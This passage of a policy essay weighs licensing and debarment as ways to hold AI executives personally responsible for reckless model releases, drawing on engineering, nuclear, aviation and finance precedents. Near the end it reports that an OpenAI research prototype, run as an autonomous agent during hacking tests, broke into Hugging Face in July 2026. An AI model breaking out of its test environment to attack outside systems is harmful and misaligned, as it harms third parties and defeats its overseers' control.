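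The record might cost her money even if nobody fined her. In the adviser data, those with misconduct were 18 percentage points more likely to leave the industry. Suppose a bad entry had the same effect on her, and leaving would cost her five years of pay at $4 million a year, the rate at which her firm A shares vested. Her expected loss would then be $3.6 million once the harm came out. If skipping the tests raises the chance of harm by 10 percentage points, and 70% of harms surface in time, her expected loss when she decides whether to skip them is about $0.25 million, a quarter of the $1 million reward. The true figure is probably lower, because some of those advisers left because their firm dismissed them or a regulator barred them, which a record alone would not do.

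The entry also protects the head of cybersecurity testing if he resigns over the release. Other employers might hold his objection against him, so the regulator should disclose his name only with his consent and otherwise give just his job title.

A file passed between employers doesn't help when an executive starts her own company, because she has no new employer to read it. The FCA's rules have the same gap, because a sole trader who appoints himself to a regulated post needs no reference. Investors could ask a founder for her file before investing, but they may want an early launch as much as she does.

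## Professional licences

A professional licence could restrain even an executive who leaves to start her own company. The licence is the state's permission to practise an occupation, and it belongs to the person, not the employer. If a state board withdraws it, she can't do licensed work for any firm, including her own.

US states have licensed engineers for more than a century. Like AI developers, engineers work in large teams and build things that can kill members of the public. But most of them don't need a licence, for a reason that would also apply to AI companies.

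### How an engineer's licence works

*The Influence of Licensing Engineers on Their Labor Market* (Hur, Kleiner and Wang, 2018) reports that Wyoming passed the first licensing law for engineers in 1907 because untrained water speculators were calling themselves engineers. Every state now has a licensing board. Candidates normally need an engineering degree. They take an exam on the fundamentals around graduation, and a second one in their own field after at least four years of work, usually under a licensed engineer. SRU's *Engineer Licensing Requirements by State*, a university guide, describes the second exam as a test of minimum competence.

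Licensed engineers must also follow a code of conduct that puts public safety first, and state licensing boards can discipline those who break it, according to *A Primer on Engineering Licensure in the United States*. Boards share their disciplinary orders, so one state can act on another's findings.

Each engineer has a personal seal, which she stamps on final drawings and reports. Missouri's statute, *Personal seal, how used, effect of* (2005), makes her personally responsible for the contents of everything she seals. Under the rule of responsible charge, she may seal only work she did or personally directed. The rule is meant to stop engineers from lending their seals to people whose work they haven't checked.

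### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981 about 1,500 people were at a dance in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri. Two walkways hung above them, one directly over the other. The upper one broke loose and both fell, killing 114 people.

In the original design, six long steel rods ran from the ceiling through the fourth-floor walkway and down to the second-floor one, so each walkway's connections held only that walkway. The steel fabricator, Havens, found such long rods impractical and proposed using one set of rods to hang the upper walkway from the ceiling and another to hang the lower walkway from the upper one. This doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections, because they now had to hold both walkways.

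The city's building code required each connection to support about 33,000 pounds. The original design could support about 20,000, so it was already unsafe, and the version Havens built could support only about 10,300, according to Zaleski's *The Fatal Engineering Flaw Behind the Deadliest Building Collapse in U.S. History* (2021).

Jack Gillum, the president of the engineering firm G.C.E. International, had put his seal on the structural drawings, and his employee Daniel Duncan ran the project. According to the Missouri Court of Appeals' ruling in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988), Duncan assured an architect that the new arrangement was safe without doing the necessary calculations. Structure magazine's *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* points out that he also approved Havens's detailed drawings without reviewing the connections,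 although his firm's rules required a check.

The engineers had another chance to find the fault after part of the lobby roof collapsed during construction in October 1979. The owner paid G.C.E. an extra fee to check the design of the whole atrium, and Gillum promised to look at every connection in the hotel himself. The firm checked only the roof steel, then reported that the walkways were satisfactory.

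Gillum and Duncan argued that fabricators customarily designed such connections. Havens had assumed the engineers had designed these. Paul Munger, who chaired the Missouri licensing board, said the responsibility was delegated but "not really picked up", according to ENR's *Paul Munger, Hyatt Walkway Collapse Investigator and Design License Arbiter*.

The Missouri Court of Appeals held that custom was no defence because the licensing law made the engineer responsible. Under that law, an engineer who sealed any document for a project was responsible for the whole project unless he attached a sealed statement listing what he was not responsible for. Gillum had attached no such statement, so he was responsible for Duncan's failures as well as his own.

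The court also approved a demanding test for gross negligence, "conscious indifference to a professional duty", which protects an engineer who makes an honest mistake. But it did not require proof of harm. The two men were "subject to discipline whether or not any collapse subsequently occurred".

The board revoked both men's licences, and the firm's, in January 1986. Gillum was also licensed in other states, and the loss followed him there, as an order from the Wisconsin Department of Regulation & Licensing shows:

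| State | Date | What the board did | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missouri | January 1986 | Revoked his licence | Findings after 27 days of hearings |
| Alabama | June 1986 | Revoked his licence | Missouri's decision and transcript |
| Colorado | July 1987 | Accepted the surrender of a licence he had held since 1955 | Missouri's findings |
| Wisconsin | March 1988 | Accepted the surrender of his licence | The losses in the other three states |

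By 1988 Gillum's address was care of KKBNA, a Colorado firm, which suggests he had changed employers. That made no difference to any of the licensing boards. He spent much of his retirement speaking at conferences about the collapse, and told one audience that any first-year engineering student could have found the mistake.

Havens proposed the change around February 1979, so the detection lag was about 29 months, almost the same as in the example of the executive at firm A. The Missouri board took another four and a half years to revoke the licences. Boards can act faster, as Colorado's did when it suspended Gillum's licence in November 1986, eight months before it settled his case.

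The two men could also still legally do some engineering after losing their licences. Missouri law let unlicensed people do engineering work if a licensed engineer directed and checked it, or if they worked for a manufacturer on its own products. Nuclear and aviation regulators can bar a person from the work altogether.

### The industrial exemption

Most states have some version of the industrial exemption, which lets manufacturers' own engineers work without a licence. In the Hyatt case it covered Havens's staff, who had proposed the change that doubled the load, so they had no licences for the board to revoke.

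Employers opposed strict licensing of engineers in the early twentieth century. They accepted it on condition that they could keep using unlicensed engineers for most tasks, according to Hur and colleagues. Employers argued that the public needed no further protection if a firm took responsibility for its engineers' work and was liable for their negligence, according to Bracken's article for Florida's engineering board. Product safety standards and lawsuits over defective products now do the job that licences do elsewhere.

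Licences are therefore common only among engineers who sell their services to the public or design public works. In 2012, 31% of American civil engineers had one, compared with 9% of electrical engineers and 9% of industrial engineers.

Engineers disagree about whether industrial exemptions from licensing are safe. NSPE's *Industrial Exemptions*, a position statement from the National Society of Professional Engineers, recommends ending them, so that anyone in responsible charge of work that could endanger the public would need a licence. ASME (2014), the mechanical engineers' society, argues that many competent people run such work without a licence, and that companies operating in several states would have to obtain several licences for each engineer with no gain in safety.

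A gas disaster in Massachusetts supports the first view. In September 2018 Columbia Gas replaced old pipes in the Merrimack Valley under a work plan that overlooked the pressure sensors on them. High-pressure gas flooded into homes, and the explosions and fires killed a teenager and damaged more than 100 buildings. No licensed engineer had to approve the plan, because gas companies were exempt from that requirement. The National Transportation Safety Board investigated and asked Massachusetts to end the exemption, and the state did so by the end of the year.

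Even if a state created a licence for AI engineers, an ordinary industrial exemption would free nearly everyone at firm A from needing it, because the firm sells a model that its own staff designed. The original argument for the exemption is weaker for AI than for most products. Outside bodies write many of the safety standards for boilers and electrical goods, while AI companies write their own safety frameworks. Firm A's liability also does little to restrain an executive who plans to leave.

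### The attempt to license software engineers

Texas became the first state to license software engineers in 1998, according to NSPE (2018). At first, people could qualify through experience alone. Texas ended that option in 2006, before a software exam existed, so applicants had to pass an exam in another branch of engineering.

Starting in 2007, the Texas board and several engineering societies worked on a software exam with the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which writes the national exams. Ten state boards sent letters of support, according to C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering*.

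NCEES first offered its licensing exam for software engineers in 2013. According to NCEES, the exam had 81 candidates in its first five sittings, and only 19 people registered for the April 2018 sitting. NCEES reviews any exam that has fewer than 50 first-time candidates at two sittings in a row, and it withdrew this one after April 2019.

One obstacle was the fundamentals exam, which candidates had to pass first. IEEE-USA, which represents American electrical and computer engineers, says many competent software engineers had backgrounds that did not prepare them for it. Software engineers can still take the computer engineering exam instead.

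Few software engineers had any reason to want a licence. The industrial exemption let software companies employ unlicensed engineers, and customers didn't ask who had sealed the code. The profession was also divided over licensing. The Association for Computing Machinery, the largest society of computer scientists, had opposed it since 1999 because it thought licensing was premature and unlikely to make software more reliable.

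An AI licence would probably fail in the same way unless the law reserved some decision for licence holders. Reserving the release decision would affect far fewer people than licensing everyone who writes code.

### What licensing does

Economists have mostly studied whether licences raise pay and prices. In theory they do, because they limit the number of people who can do the work. For engineers the effect seems to be small. Hur and colleagues used census surveys from 2001 to 2012 to compare engineers in the states with the strictest licensing rules to engineers elsewhere. After allowing for factors such as education and experience, they found no reliable difference in hourly pay or hours worked.

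This fits the exemption, since employers can hire unlicensed engineers for most tasks. But the surveys did not show who had a licence, so the study could have missed a benefit that went only to licence holders.

Licensing has clearer costs in health care. Morris Kleiner and colleagues (2016) found that children's routine check-ups cost 3% to 16% more in states that restricted what nurse practitioners could do without a doctor. The restrictions did not reduce infant deaths.

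Evidence that licensing improves quality is mixed. A 2015 White House review found that stricter licensing was associated with better quality in only two of 12 studies. The best evidence in favour concerns midwives. Mark Anderson and colleagues (2020) compared American states and cities that began licensing midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940, and found that licensing cut maternal deaths by 7% to 8%. Doctors already knew how to prevent many of those deaths, for instance by washing their hands, so licences could require midwives to know this too. There is much less agreement, however, on how to test an AI model for dangerous abilities.

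Licences can also discourage people from moving between states. Janna Johnson and Morris Kleiner (2020) found that people in occupations with state-specific exams moved 7% less often than others, but found no such effect where the exam was national, as it is in engineering. Some states, including Louisiana, now make it easier for newcomers to use a licence from elsewhere. LES (2025), Louisiana's engineering society, has discussed how that state's law might affect the profession. An AI licence would need to be national from the start, because a model released in California is available in every state the same day.

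None of these studies measured whether a licence makes engineers take fewer risks. The Hyatt case shows that a board can punish an engineer wherever he works, but not how many other engineers did an extra calculation because of the punishment.

### Proposals to license AI engineers

*AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), by Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, is the most detailed proposal. Sharma proposes that Congress create a federal board and require a licence to build commercial AI products. Candidates would need approved training, including in safety and ethics. Professional bodies would write technical standards, and a tribunal could fine engineers or suspend or revoke their licences. People harmed by a careless engineer could also sue for malpractice. According to Fordham, a witness mentioned the plan at a Senate subcommittee hearing.

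In the Hyatt case, the ethics committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers decided that the engineer whose seal approved the final design was responsible for every part of it. Sharma would apply the same rule to whoever gives final approval to an AI product, making that person responsible for everything from the choice of training data to the attempts to break the safeguards. The licence holder would then be close to the release decision.

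She also expects a licence to help engineers resist pressure from their employers. A hospital can't order a doctor to see more patients than she can safely treat, because the doctor would be committing malpractice. An AI engineer could refuse an unsafe release for the same reason, and would keep her licence if she then left to join a rival or start a company.

The surgeon Dana Suskind proposes an oath for AI engineers in *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say* (2025). An oath might influence people who already want to be careful, but without a licence, a board has nothing to take away from those who break it.

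The main objection to licensing is that AI engineering has no settled body of good practice to examine people on. For this reason, the legal scholar Bryan Choi, who has supported treating software developers as professionals, doubts that the idea suits AI. Sharma replies that creating a profession is how a field develops standards, and that doctors prescribe drugs without always knowing why they work. But doctors have trials showing that the drugs work. She also cites American psychiatry's diagnostic manual as an example to follow, but thousands of experts spent six years on it, and tests for AI models can become outdated within months.

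Her malpractice rule has a related weakness. Courts would judge an engineer by what others in the field normally do, which protects people who try reasonable new methods. But if every leading company skips tests to launch sooner, skipping tests becomes normal. The Missouri court could reject custom as a defence because the law said plainly who was responsible. An AI board would similarly need written minimum rules that companies couldn't relax by all ignoring them.

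Licences can also keep capable people out. Many AI researchers trained in physics or mathematics, or taught themselves, like the software engineers whom the fundamentals exam deterred. Sharma accepts that professions use licences to limit competition, and she would fill half the board with people who don't practise AI engineering. She argues that licensing people is better for competition than licensing companies, which would favour the largest firms. She also wants Congress to fund the board properly, because American medical boards lack the staff to police doctors well.

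Her proposal leaves out research labs because, she says, they aren't building systems for the public. That would exclude many releases to a company's own staff, which can also be dangerous. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was still in testing.

A licence for engineers may also fail to restrain the managers above them. On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing its crew of seven. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, had advised against launching in the cold. A senior manager told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and the company recommended launching. A licence would have given Lund more to lose by giving in, but it would not have restrained the manager who pressed him unless that manager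 had needed one too.

### Who would have held the licence at firm A?

Under present US law, nobody needs a licence to test an AI model or approve its release. If a federal board licensed AI engineers and Congress did not exempt companies that build their own models, the effect would depend on which of these two roles required a licence.

If only testers needed a licence, the head of cybersecurity testing would hold one and the executive might not. He objected in writing when she skipped three tests, so he would presumably refuse to seal the results. If the law allowed a release without his seal, she could overrule him, and the licensing board would have no licence of hers to revoke. If the law required a seal, she could look for another licensed employee willing to give it. That person would be risking a career to meet her launch date, so she might not find anyone, but the company could also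 promote someone junior and ambitious to get the seal.

It would be better to require whoever makes the release decision to hold the licence. At OpenAI that would be the chief executive or his designee. Some executives couldn't pass a technical exam, so their companies would have to give the final decision to someone who could. The law would also have to bar anyone without a licence from ordering a release, or the chief executive could take back the authority to decide.

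If our executive needed a personal licence, she could lose it over the skipped tests and be unable to approve releases at firm B. Suppose that cost her five years' pay, or $20 million. With the same 10% added chance of harm and 70% discovery rate as before, her expected loss would be $1.4 million, which is more than the $1 million reward. But this assumes that the board always revokes the licence. If it did so in fewer than about 71% of cases, she would still gain by skipping the tests.

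The Missouri court's ruling that discipline does not depend on a collapse suggests a stronger deterrent. An AI board could check releases at random and punish a skipped test before it harmed anyone. If a decision-maker stood to gain $1 million by skipping a test and lose $20 million if her licence were revoked, checking one release in 20 would make her expected loss equal to her gain, provided the board always noticed missing tests in the releases it checked and always revoked the licence. If she could find other well-paid work and lost only $10 million, the board would need to check one in ten.

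Engineering boards mostly wait for complaints, and Missouri's board brought its case against Gillum and Duncan two and a half years after the walkways fell. The independent AI audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could find skipped tests much earlier, but the state has no AI licensing board to receive the findings.

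## Debarment

Debarment is an official order that keeps a person out of a role or an industry at any employer. Unlike revoking a licence, it doesn't require the person to have one, and nobody has a licence to approve AI releases. Anyone may do the work until the authorities order them to stop, so a government could bar a reckless executive without first making all executives qualify for a licence.

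Dismissal is weaker than debarment because it ends one job and leaves other employers free to hire the person. *The Wandering Officer* (Grunwald and Rappaport, 2020) follows 98,000 police officers in Florida over 30 years. In an average year, nearly 1,100 officers on duty had previously been fired. They took a long time to find new jobs and tended to end up at smaller, poorer agencies. They were also more likely than other recruits to lose their next job or to receive a complaint about their moral character.

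### The main forms

| Form | What the authority must show | How long it lasts | What it closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US officer and director bar | Securities fraud, and unfitness to serve | A fixed term or life | Top posts and board seats at companies that report to the SEC |
| US bank prohibition order | Misconduct; harm to the bank or gain to the person; and dishonesty or disregard for the bank's safety | Until regulators lift it | Any role at an insured bank or credit union |
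| UK prohibition order | The person is not fit and proper | Until the regulator revokes it | The financial roles named in the order |
| UK director disqualification | Unfit conduct, usually at a company that became insolvent | 2 to 15 years | Forming or managing a company |
| US drug debarment | Usually a criminal conviction | Up to five years, or life | Any service to a company that has or seeks a drug approval |
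| US nuclear order | Deliberate misconduct | A fixed term or life | Licensed nuclear work |
| US airline rule | A material contribution to another airline's loss of its certificate | No fixed end | Control or key management of a new airline |
| Chinese data-protection ban | Direct responsibility for a serious violation | "A certain period" | Senior posts at related companies |

American courts can bar someone who has committed securities fraud from serving as an officer or director. The SEC obtained 124 of these bars in the year to September 2024. They cover only companies that report to the SEC, which leaves out most AI start-ups because they are private. Elizabeth Holmes accepted a ten-year bar in March 2018 for misleading investors in Theranos, her blood-testing company. Theranos was also private, so she went on running it until prosecutors charged her that June.

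Banking bars reach further. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a U.S. bank regulator, can base an order on what someone did at another bank or another kind of business. Under the U.S. Code, bank regulators and the regulator of the big housing-finance companies can also start a case up to six years after a person leaves. John Stumpf of Wells Fargo accepted a lifetime ban from banking in January 2020, more than three years after he resigned.

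Britain's best-known prohibition order is the one against Jes Staley of Barclays, for approving a misleading letter in 2019 that denied he had been close to Jeffrey Epstein. Staley had called Epstein one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends in emails, according to the FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025). The order bars him from senior management and other influential posts at any regulated firm, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Upper Tribunal upholds FCA's prohibition against Jes Staley* (2025). He could still take a junior job at a British bank, or run a bank in a country whose regulator allowed it.

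The FCA had also proposed to fine Staley £1.8 million. The tribunal upheld the ban but cut the fine to £1.1 million because Barclays had since decided to withhold his deferred shares, according to Mondaq's *Upper Tribunal upholds ban from financial services industry senior management roles*. LexisNexis' *Upper Tribunal upholds FCA prohibition of former Barclays CEO Staley* (2025) explains that a prohibition order is meant to protect the public, not to punish, so the person's financial losses don't make it less necessary.

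In a smaller case this year, a tribunal also cut two people's fines but upheld their bans. Solicitors Journal's *Fenech v Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) reports that the fine on Heather Dunne, a pension adviser, fell from £399,817 to £41,230, and the fine on her firm's owner, Richard Fenech, from £270,646 to £16,046.

Britain also disqualifies about 1,000 company directors a year, mostly after a company has failed. Managing a company while disqualified is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, and can make the person liable for the company's debts. But a rich AI developer could release a dangerous model without coming close to insolvency. The government can seek disqualification in the public interest when a company is solvent, though it uses that power much less.

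Drug debarment puts the strongest restrictions on the next employer. Congress created it in 1992, after makers of generic drugs bribed officials at the Food and Drug Administration. A person convicted of a felony connected with a drug's approval may never again provide services "in any capacity" to a company that has or wants an approval. Every applicant must certify that it has used no debarred person, and it can pay up to $1 million for knowingly using one. Under a similar rule for AI, Firm B would have to check whether a candidate was debarred before hiring them. However, the drug rule normally requires a conviction, and approving a reckless AI release is not a crime.

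### Davis-Besse

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can bar people who hold no licence of their own. Its *Deliberate misconduct* rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations, covers employees of the companies that run reactors, as well as contractors, suppliers and consultants.

In August 2001 the NRC asked operators of one common type of reactor whether the nozzles on top of the reactor vessel were cracking. Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant run by FirstEnergy, replied that it had inspected the vessel's head and seen no sign of leaking nozzles, but heavy deposits of boric acid had hidden many of the nozzles from its cameras. Partly because of these answers, the NRC let the plant run until February 2002 instead of making it shut down for inspection by the end of December. In March the company found that acid had eaten a hole at least four inches wide through more than six inches of steel. Only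 a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held in the reactor's coolant.

David Geisen, the manager of design engineering, had signed off on the answers and presented some of them himself. On 4 January 2006 the NRC (2006) concluded that he had known they were false and barred him from licensed nuclear work for five years, with immediate effect. He had already left FirstEnergy. If he was working for another licensed company, the order required him to stop at once, give that employer a copy, and tell the NRC who it was. If he accepted his first new nuclear job within five years after the ban ended, he would have to notify the NRC within 20 days and explain why it should trust him.

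Geisen had moved to another nuclear plant, Kewaunee in Wisconsin. He lost that job because of the order, according to the NRC's *In the Matter of David Geisen* (2006). His income halved, and he used retirement savings to start a business that kept him away from his family. The NRC barred three other former FirstEnergy employees on the same day, two for five years and one for one year. A fifth, the engineer Andrew Siemaszko, later agreed to a bar lasting until April 2010, according to the NRC's *Atomic Safety and Licensing Board Approves Settlement in Siemaszko Case*.

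Then the case against Geisen failed. In *Post-Trial Brief of David Geisen*, Geisen (2009) argued that the NRC's staff had confused what people sent him with what he knew. He received 15 to 40 emails a day, and the important ones about the vessel's head were addressed to other engineers and copied to him. A majority of a three-judge administrative panel set the order aside in August 2009, and the commissioners upheld that decision a year later. Yet a federal jury had convicted him on three of five criminal charges over the same events. The results are compatible because the jury could convict him for deliberately avoiding the truth, while the NRC had accused him of knowing it.

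By August 2009 Geisen had spent more than three and a half years under a five-year ban that the NRC's staff could not prove he deserved. He asked the NRC for more than $250,000 in legal fees. The judges refused, partly because they thought the staff had reasonable grounds, according to the NRC's *Memorandum and Order (Denying Application for Attorneys' Fees)* (2011). FirstEnergy had also agreed to indemnify him, so it was unclear whether he or the company had borne the fees.

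### An airline's former managers

When American aviation regulators revoked a bad airline's certificate, its managers could set up a new company with a clean record. A pilot who loses a certificate must generally wait a year to reapply, but Lambert (2020) points out in *Contributing to Crashes* that a manager may have no certificate to lose.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Issuing or denying a certificate*, current to June 2026, closes this gap. The FAA may refuse a certificate to a new airline if one of its key managers, such as the director of safety, operations or maintenance, controlled or held a similar post at a company whose certificate the FAA has revoked or is revoking. It may also refuse if someone who would control the new airline or own a substantial part of it had similar control or ownership of such a company. In either case, the person must have "materially contributed to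 the circumstances causing revocation".

In one case, the FAA revoked the certificate of a small operator, Aero Sport, on 5 September 1984. A week later a new company, BG Aviation, applied for one. Its listed owners were the wives of the two brothers who had owned Aero Sport. It planned to use Aero Sport's aircraft, some of its managers and a version of its manual. The proposed maintenance director had been involved in 18 of the 29 instances of improper maintenance that led to the revocation. The FAA refused the application, and a judge upheld the refusal.

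The rule did not cover repair shops until much later. In January 2003, part of a propeller blade broke off a small Beech aircraft, which crashed and killed the pilot. The chief inspector at the shop that had overhauled the propeller had previously worked at another shop that had lost its certificate over bad propeller work. The FAA extended the rule to repair shops in 2014. It also started making findings against individuals when it revoked a shop's certificate, and letting them contest the findings at a hearing. After it shut down a propeller shop called Arlet for falsifying records, the FAA (2022) issued a notice of such a finding against the shop's accountable manager. A future employer can then learn of the finding before hiring him.

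The FAA refused to limit the repair-shop rule to people who knew they were breaking the regulations. It could set a lower standard of proof than the NRC because the consequence is milder. When the airline industry complained in the 1970s that the rule amounted to a "life sentence", the FAA replied that a person's history was only one factor and that its local offices would judge each application separately. In practice, a new airline that needs a certificate quickly has good reason to hire someone the rule doesn't cover.

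This rule best fits the case of an executive who leaves firm A and founds a company, because it covers owners as well as employees. But it works through certificates, and AI companies don't need a certificate to release a model.

### China's bans

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, lets regulators penalize individual managers at technology companies. For a serious violation, they can fine the people directly responsible up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000) and bar them for "a certain period" from serving as a director, supervisor, senior manager or data-protection officer at related companies. The law doesn't define the period or specify which companies count as related, so officials have wide discretion.

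In July 2022 China's internet regulator fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8.026 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion. It also fined the chairman, Cheng Wei, and the president, Jean Liu, 1 million yuan each. It did not announce a ban on either, and both stayed in their posts. A ban would have been a much more serious penalty, because the fines were trivial for people of their wealth.

An American version of this power would avoid the main weakness of the officer and director bar, because it would apply whether or not the company was listed or had misled investors. But Congress would have to define the violation much more tightly. A regulator that can remove executives for vaguely defined offences can also use the threat of removal to influence what their companies publish or whom they criticise.

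### What the evidence covers

Nobody seems to have measured whether the prospect of being barred makes managers more careful. Regulators can count the people they bar, but not the decisions that other people changed to avoid being barred. The studies of hiring and misconduct among financial advisers don't separate the effects of bars from those of dismissals and bad publicity.

Bars are also so rare that most managers may not think about them. The NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report* lists 73 serious enforcement actions for 2024, only one of which barred a person. The NRC barred David Huey, a manager at an industrial radiography company, for three years for deliberately sending a worker to do radiography without the required second person. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026) counts 71 actions in 2025. Of these, 68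 were violation notices, with or without a fine, so at most three could have been bars.

The people who do get barred have usually done something blatant. In Geisen's case, the NRC's staff produced a list of 50 five-year bans. His lawyers excluded the three from Davis-Besse and said that 44 of the other 47 involved direct evidence of intentional misconduct, such as confessions, falsified records and stolen copies of exams. The lawyers had an interest in that conclusion, but the list suggests that regulators seldom try to bar someone for bad judgement.

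Most evidence on later careers concerns people whose jobs were already in danger. Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin (2008) tracked 2,206 people whom American authorities held responsible for false company accounts between 1978 and 2006. About 93% had lost their jobs by the time the proceedings ended. Some also received bars, but most would have been out of work without one, so we can't tell from this figure how much a bar adds to job losses.

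Geisen's case separates the effect of the bar from that of the accusations, though it is only one case. In February 2006, nearly a month after a grand jury had indicted him, his last employer wrote that it would welcome a discussion about rehiring him if the NRC lifted its order. The company was willing to take him back despite the public accusations, so only the bar kept him out. This fits the evidence on mortgage bankers, whose careers barely suffered after deals they had signed went bad.

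### Delay and proof

A ban can take longer to come into force than a typical job lasts. Global Relay's *FCA work in review* (2025) reports that in 2025 a tribunal upheld bans on three bond traders for manipulating the market in June and July 2016. The FCA decided in 2021 to ban Markos Markou, a mortgage broker. A tribunal disagreed, the Court of Appeal restored the ban, and it became final only in July 2025. Staley's ban took nearly six years from the date of the letter. A British ban generally has no effect while the person challenges it in the tribunal.

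The NRC can make a ban take effect immediately, but then someone may serve most of it before a judge hears their defence. The NRC's judges can suspend a ban while the case continues, and they voted two to one to do so for Joseph Shea, a former vice president of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, according to Nuclear Employer Alert's *NRC Board Grants TVA Executive's Motion to Aside Immediate Effectiveness*.

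For AI, a better compromise would be a temporary order that stopped an executive from approving releases but let her keep her job and pay until the hearing. Both the harm from a mistaken order and the risk of leaving her in place would be small. The hearing would need a firm deadline, or the temporary order would become the punishment.

The standard of proof is a harder problem. If a regulator must show that an executive knew a release was unsafe, executives who read less are harder to debar. Any senior person at an AI company who receives dozens of test reports and messages a day could use Geisen's defence. A signed certificate listing every skipped test would weaken that defence, because the executive who signed it could not plausibly claim to have overlooked those tests.

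Alternatively, a regulator could require proof of more serious fault for heavier restrictions. It could ban someone from the whole industry only for deliberate misconduct, but exclude her from release decisions for a few years if she had carelessly approved a release that broke the company's safety framework. The airline rule already works roughly this way.

### Scarce experts, borders and new job titles

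AI companies would object that few researchers know how to train a frontier model, and that banning one of them would slow useful work, including work on safety. This is a good argument against banning people from the industry, but a weak one against banning them from release decisions. A barred executive could continue doing research while someone else decided whether to release the result. Approving a release takes judgement and the nerve to say no, and more people have those qualities than can design a training run.

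A bar also has no force abroad. Geisen's order covered activities licensed by the NRC or by states acting under agreements with it, and it wouldn't have stopped a French reactor operator from hiring him. AI executives can move abroad more easily than engineers tied to a plant, and their new company can sell to the same customers over the internet. A government could partly address this with a requirement modeled on the drug rule, under which any company selling access to a frontier model in its market, wherever it is based, must certify that no barred person approved the release. This wouldn't cover a foreign developer that published its model's weights for anyone to download.

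Some people also keep doing the barred work under another job title. Michael Milken, the bond financier, accepted a lifetime ban from the securities industry in 1991 and went on advising companies on large deals as a consultant. In 1998 he agreed to pay $47 million, his fees plus interest, to settle the SEC's claim that he had broken the ban.

Regulators have learned to write broad orders. The order against Shea barred him from "engaging in, supervising, directing, or in any other way conducting" licensed work. For AI, an order would have to cover setting launch dates, deciding which tests to run, and appointing or overruling the person who signs. Otherwise a barred executive could keep the same influence as an adviser to the chief executive.

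A founder is harder to exclude than an employee, because she may control the votes that choose everyone else even after losing her title. The airline rule is unusual in treating ownership as a problem in itself. Applying it to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would force a founder to sell her shares or place her votes with a trustee, and a court would want very strong evidence before allowing that.

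### The executive at month 30 and in year six

No American authority can currently bar the executive from approving releases at firm B just because a release she approved at firm A was reckless. The SEC could seek an officer and director bar if she had deceived investors about the missing tests. The Federal Trade Commission could try to attach conditions to her next job, as it did with Drizly's chief executive.

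Suppose Congress gave an AI regulator the NRC's power to bar individuals. Investigators find the harm at month 30, and the dated record shows that she skipped three tests despite a written objection. The regulator orders her to stop making release decisions for five years, and firm B must comply. Firm B could reimburse her for a fine or replace shares she lost, but it can't restore her right to make those decisions.

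How well debarment works depends on how quickly the regulator acts. The NRC issued its order against Geisen 46 months after the discovery of the hole at Davis-Besse. At that pace, the order would come in month 76, after she had spent more than five years at firm B and perhaps approved a dozen more models. Filing records on the day of each release should make the investigation much faster, but nobody has tried it.

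A bar also needs to cost enough to deter her. Suppose it halves her pay of $4 million a year, as Geisen's order halved his income. Over five years she would lose $10 million. If skipping the tests adds a 10% chance of harm, and 70% of harms surface in time, her expected loss is $0.70 million, less than the $1 million reward for skipping them. If the regulator won only half its cases, her expected loss would fall to $0.35 million. A ten-year bar would cost her $20 million, as much as losing a licence, so it too would deter her only if the regulator won most of its cases.

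These sums leave out the value that people who are already rich place on the role itself. An executive who has sold $50 million of shares may not care about $2 million a year, but may care a lot about running the next important release, so losing the role could deter her more than any deduction from her pay.

If the harm appears in month 66, the government may be too late to seek a bar. A general federal limit gives it five years to seek a penalty, and courts have sometimes treated a bar as a penalty. Counted from the release, that period would have ended in month 60. The bank regulators' rule allows six years from her departure, which would give the government until month 84. Since 2021 the SEC has had ten years to seek a bar in cases of deliberate fraud. A ten-year limit for AI would end in month 120, late enough for an investigation as slow as the one at Davis-Besse, which would finish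 in month 112. British prohibition orders have no time limit, because they depend on whether the person is fit now.

That question would be harder to answer after nine years. If she had approved 20 careful releases at firm B since then, a bar would do little to protect the public. If she had retired, it would not affect her. A late bar would still make sense if she had kept skipping tests, and firm B's release records would show whether she had.

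If she had left to found her own company, there would be no employer to persuade, and an order against her personally would still apply. A version of the airline rule could cover her even without a full ban. The New York office that lists large developers' owners could ask which companies are owned or run by someone with a finding against them for an earlier release, and inspect those companies first.

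Debarment could also protect the head of cybersecurity testing, who objected and resigned. The NRC issued its order against Shea for his part in retaliating against an employee, which nuclear regulations forbid. If the executive had forced the tester out for objecting, a similar rule would let the regulator bar the executive for the retaliation, even if the release never hurt anyone.

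## Can blame for a release decision be fixed on one person

Malus, clawback, fines, records, licences and bars all rest on the assumption that the executive is the right person to pursue. This requires that one person made the decision, and that investigators can trace the harm back to it and judge it fairly despite knowing the outcome. The threat of punishment must also improve decisions, and the punishment must fall on whoever was at fault. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a hard test of these assumptions, because it is still difficult to say who was to blame even though OpenAI and outside investigators have published a great deal about it.

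### The Hugging Face record

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with the ExploitGym tests. The models ran as autonomous agents inside sealed virtual computers, without the safeguards OpenAI puts on its public versions. The model that led the attack was a research prototype that only a few staff used. OpenAI never planned to sell it, but letting staff use a model is also a release decision.

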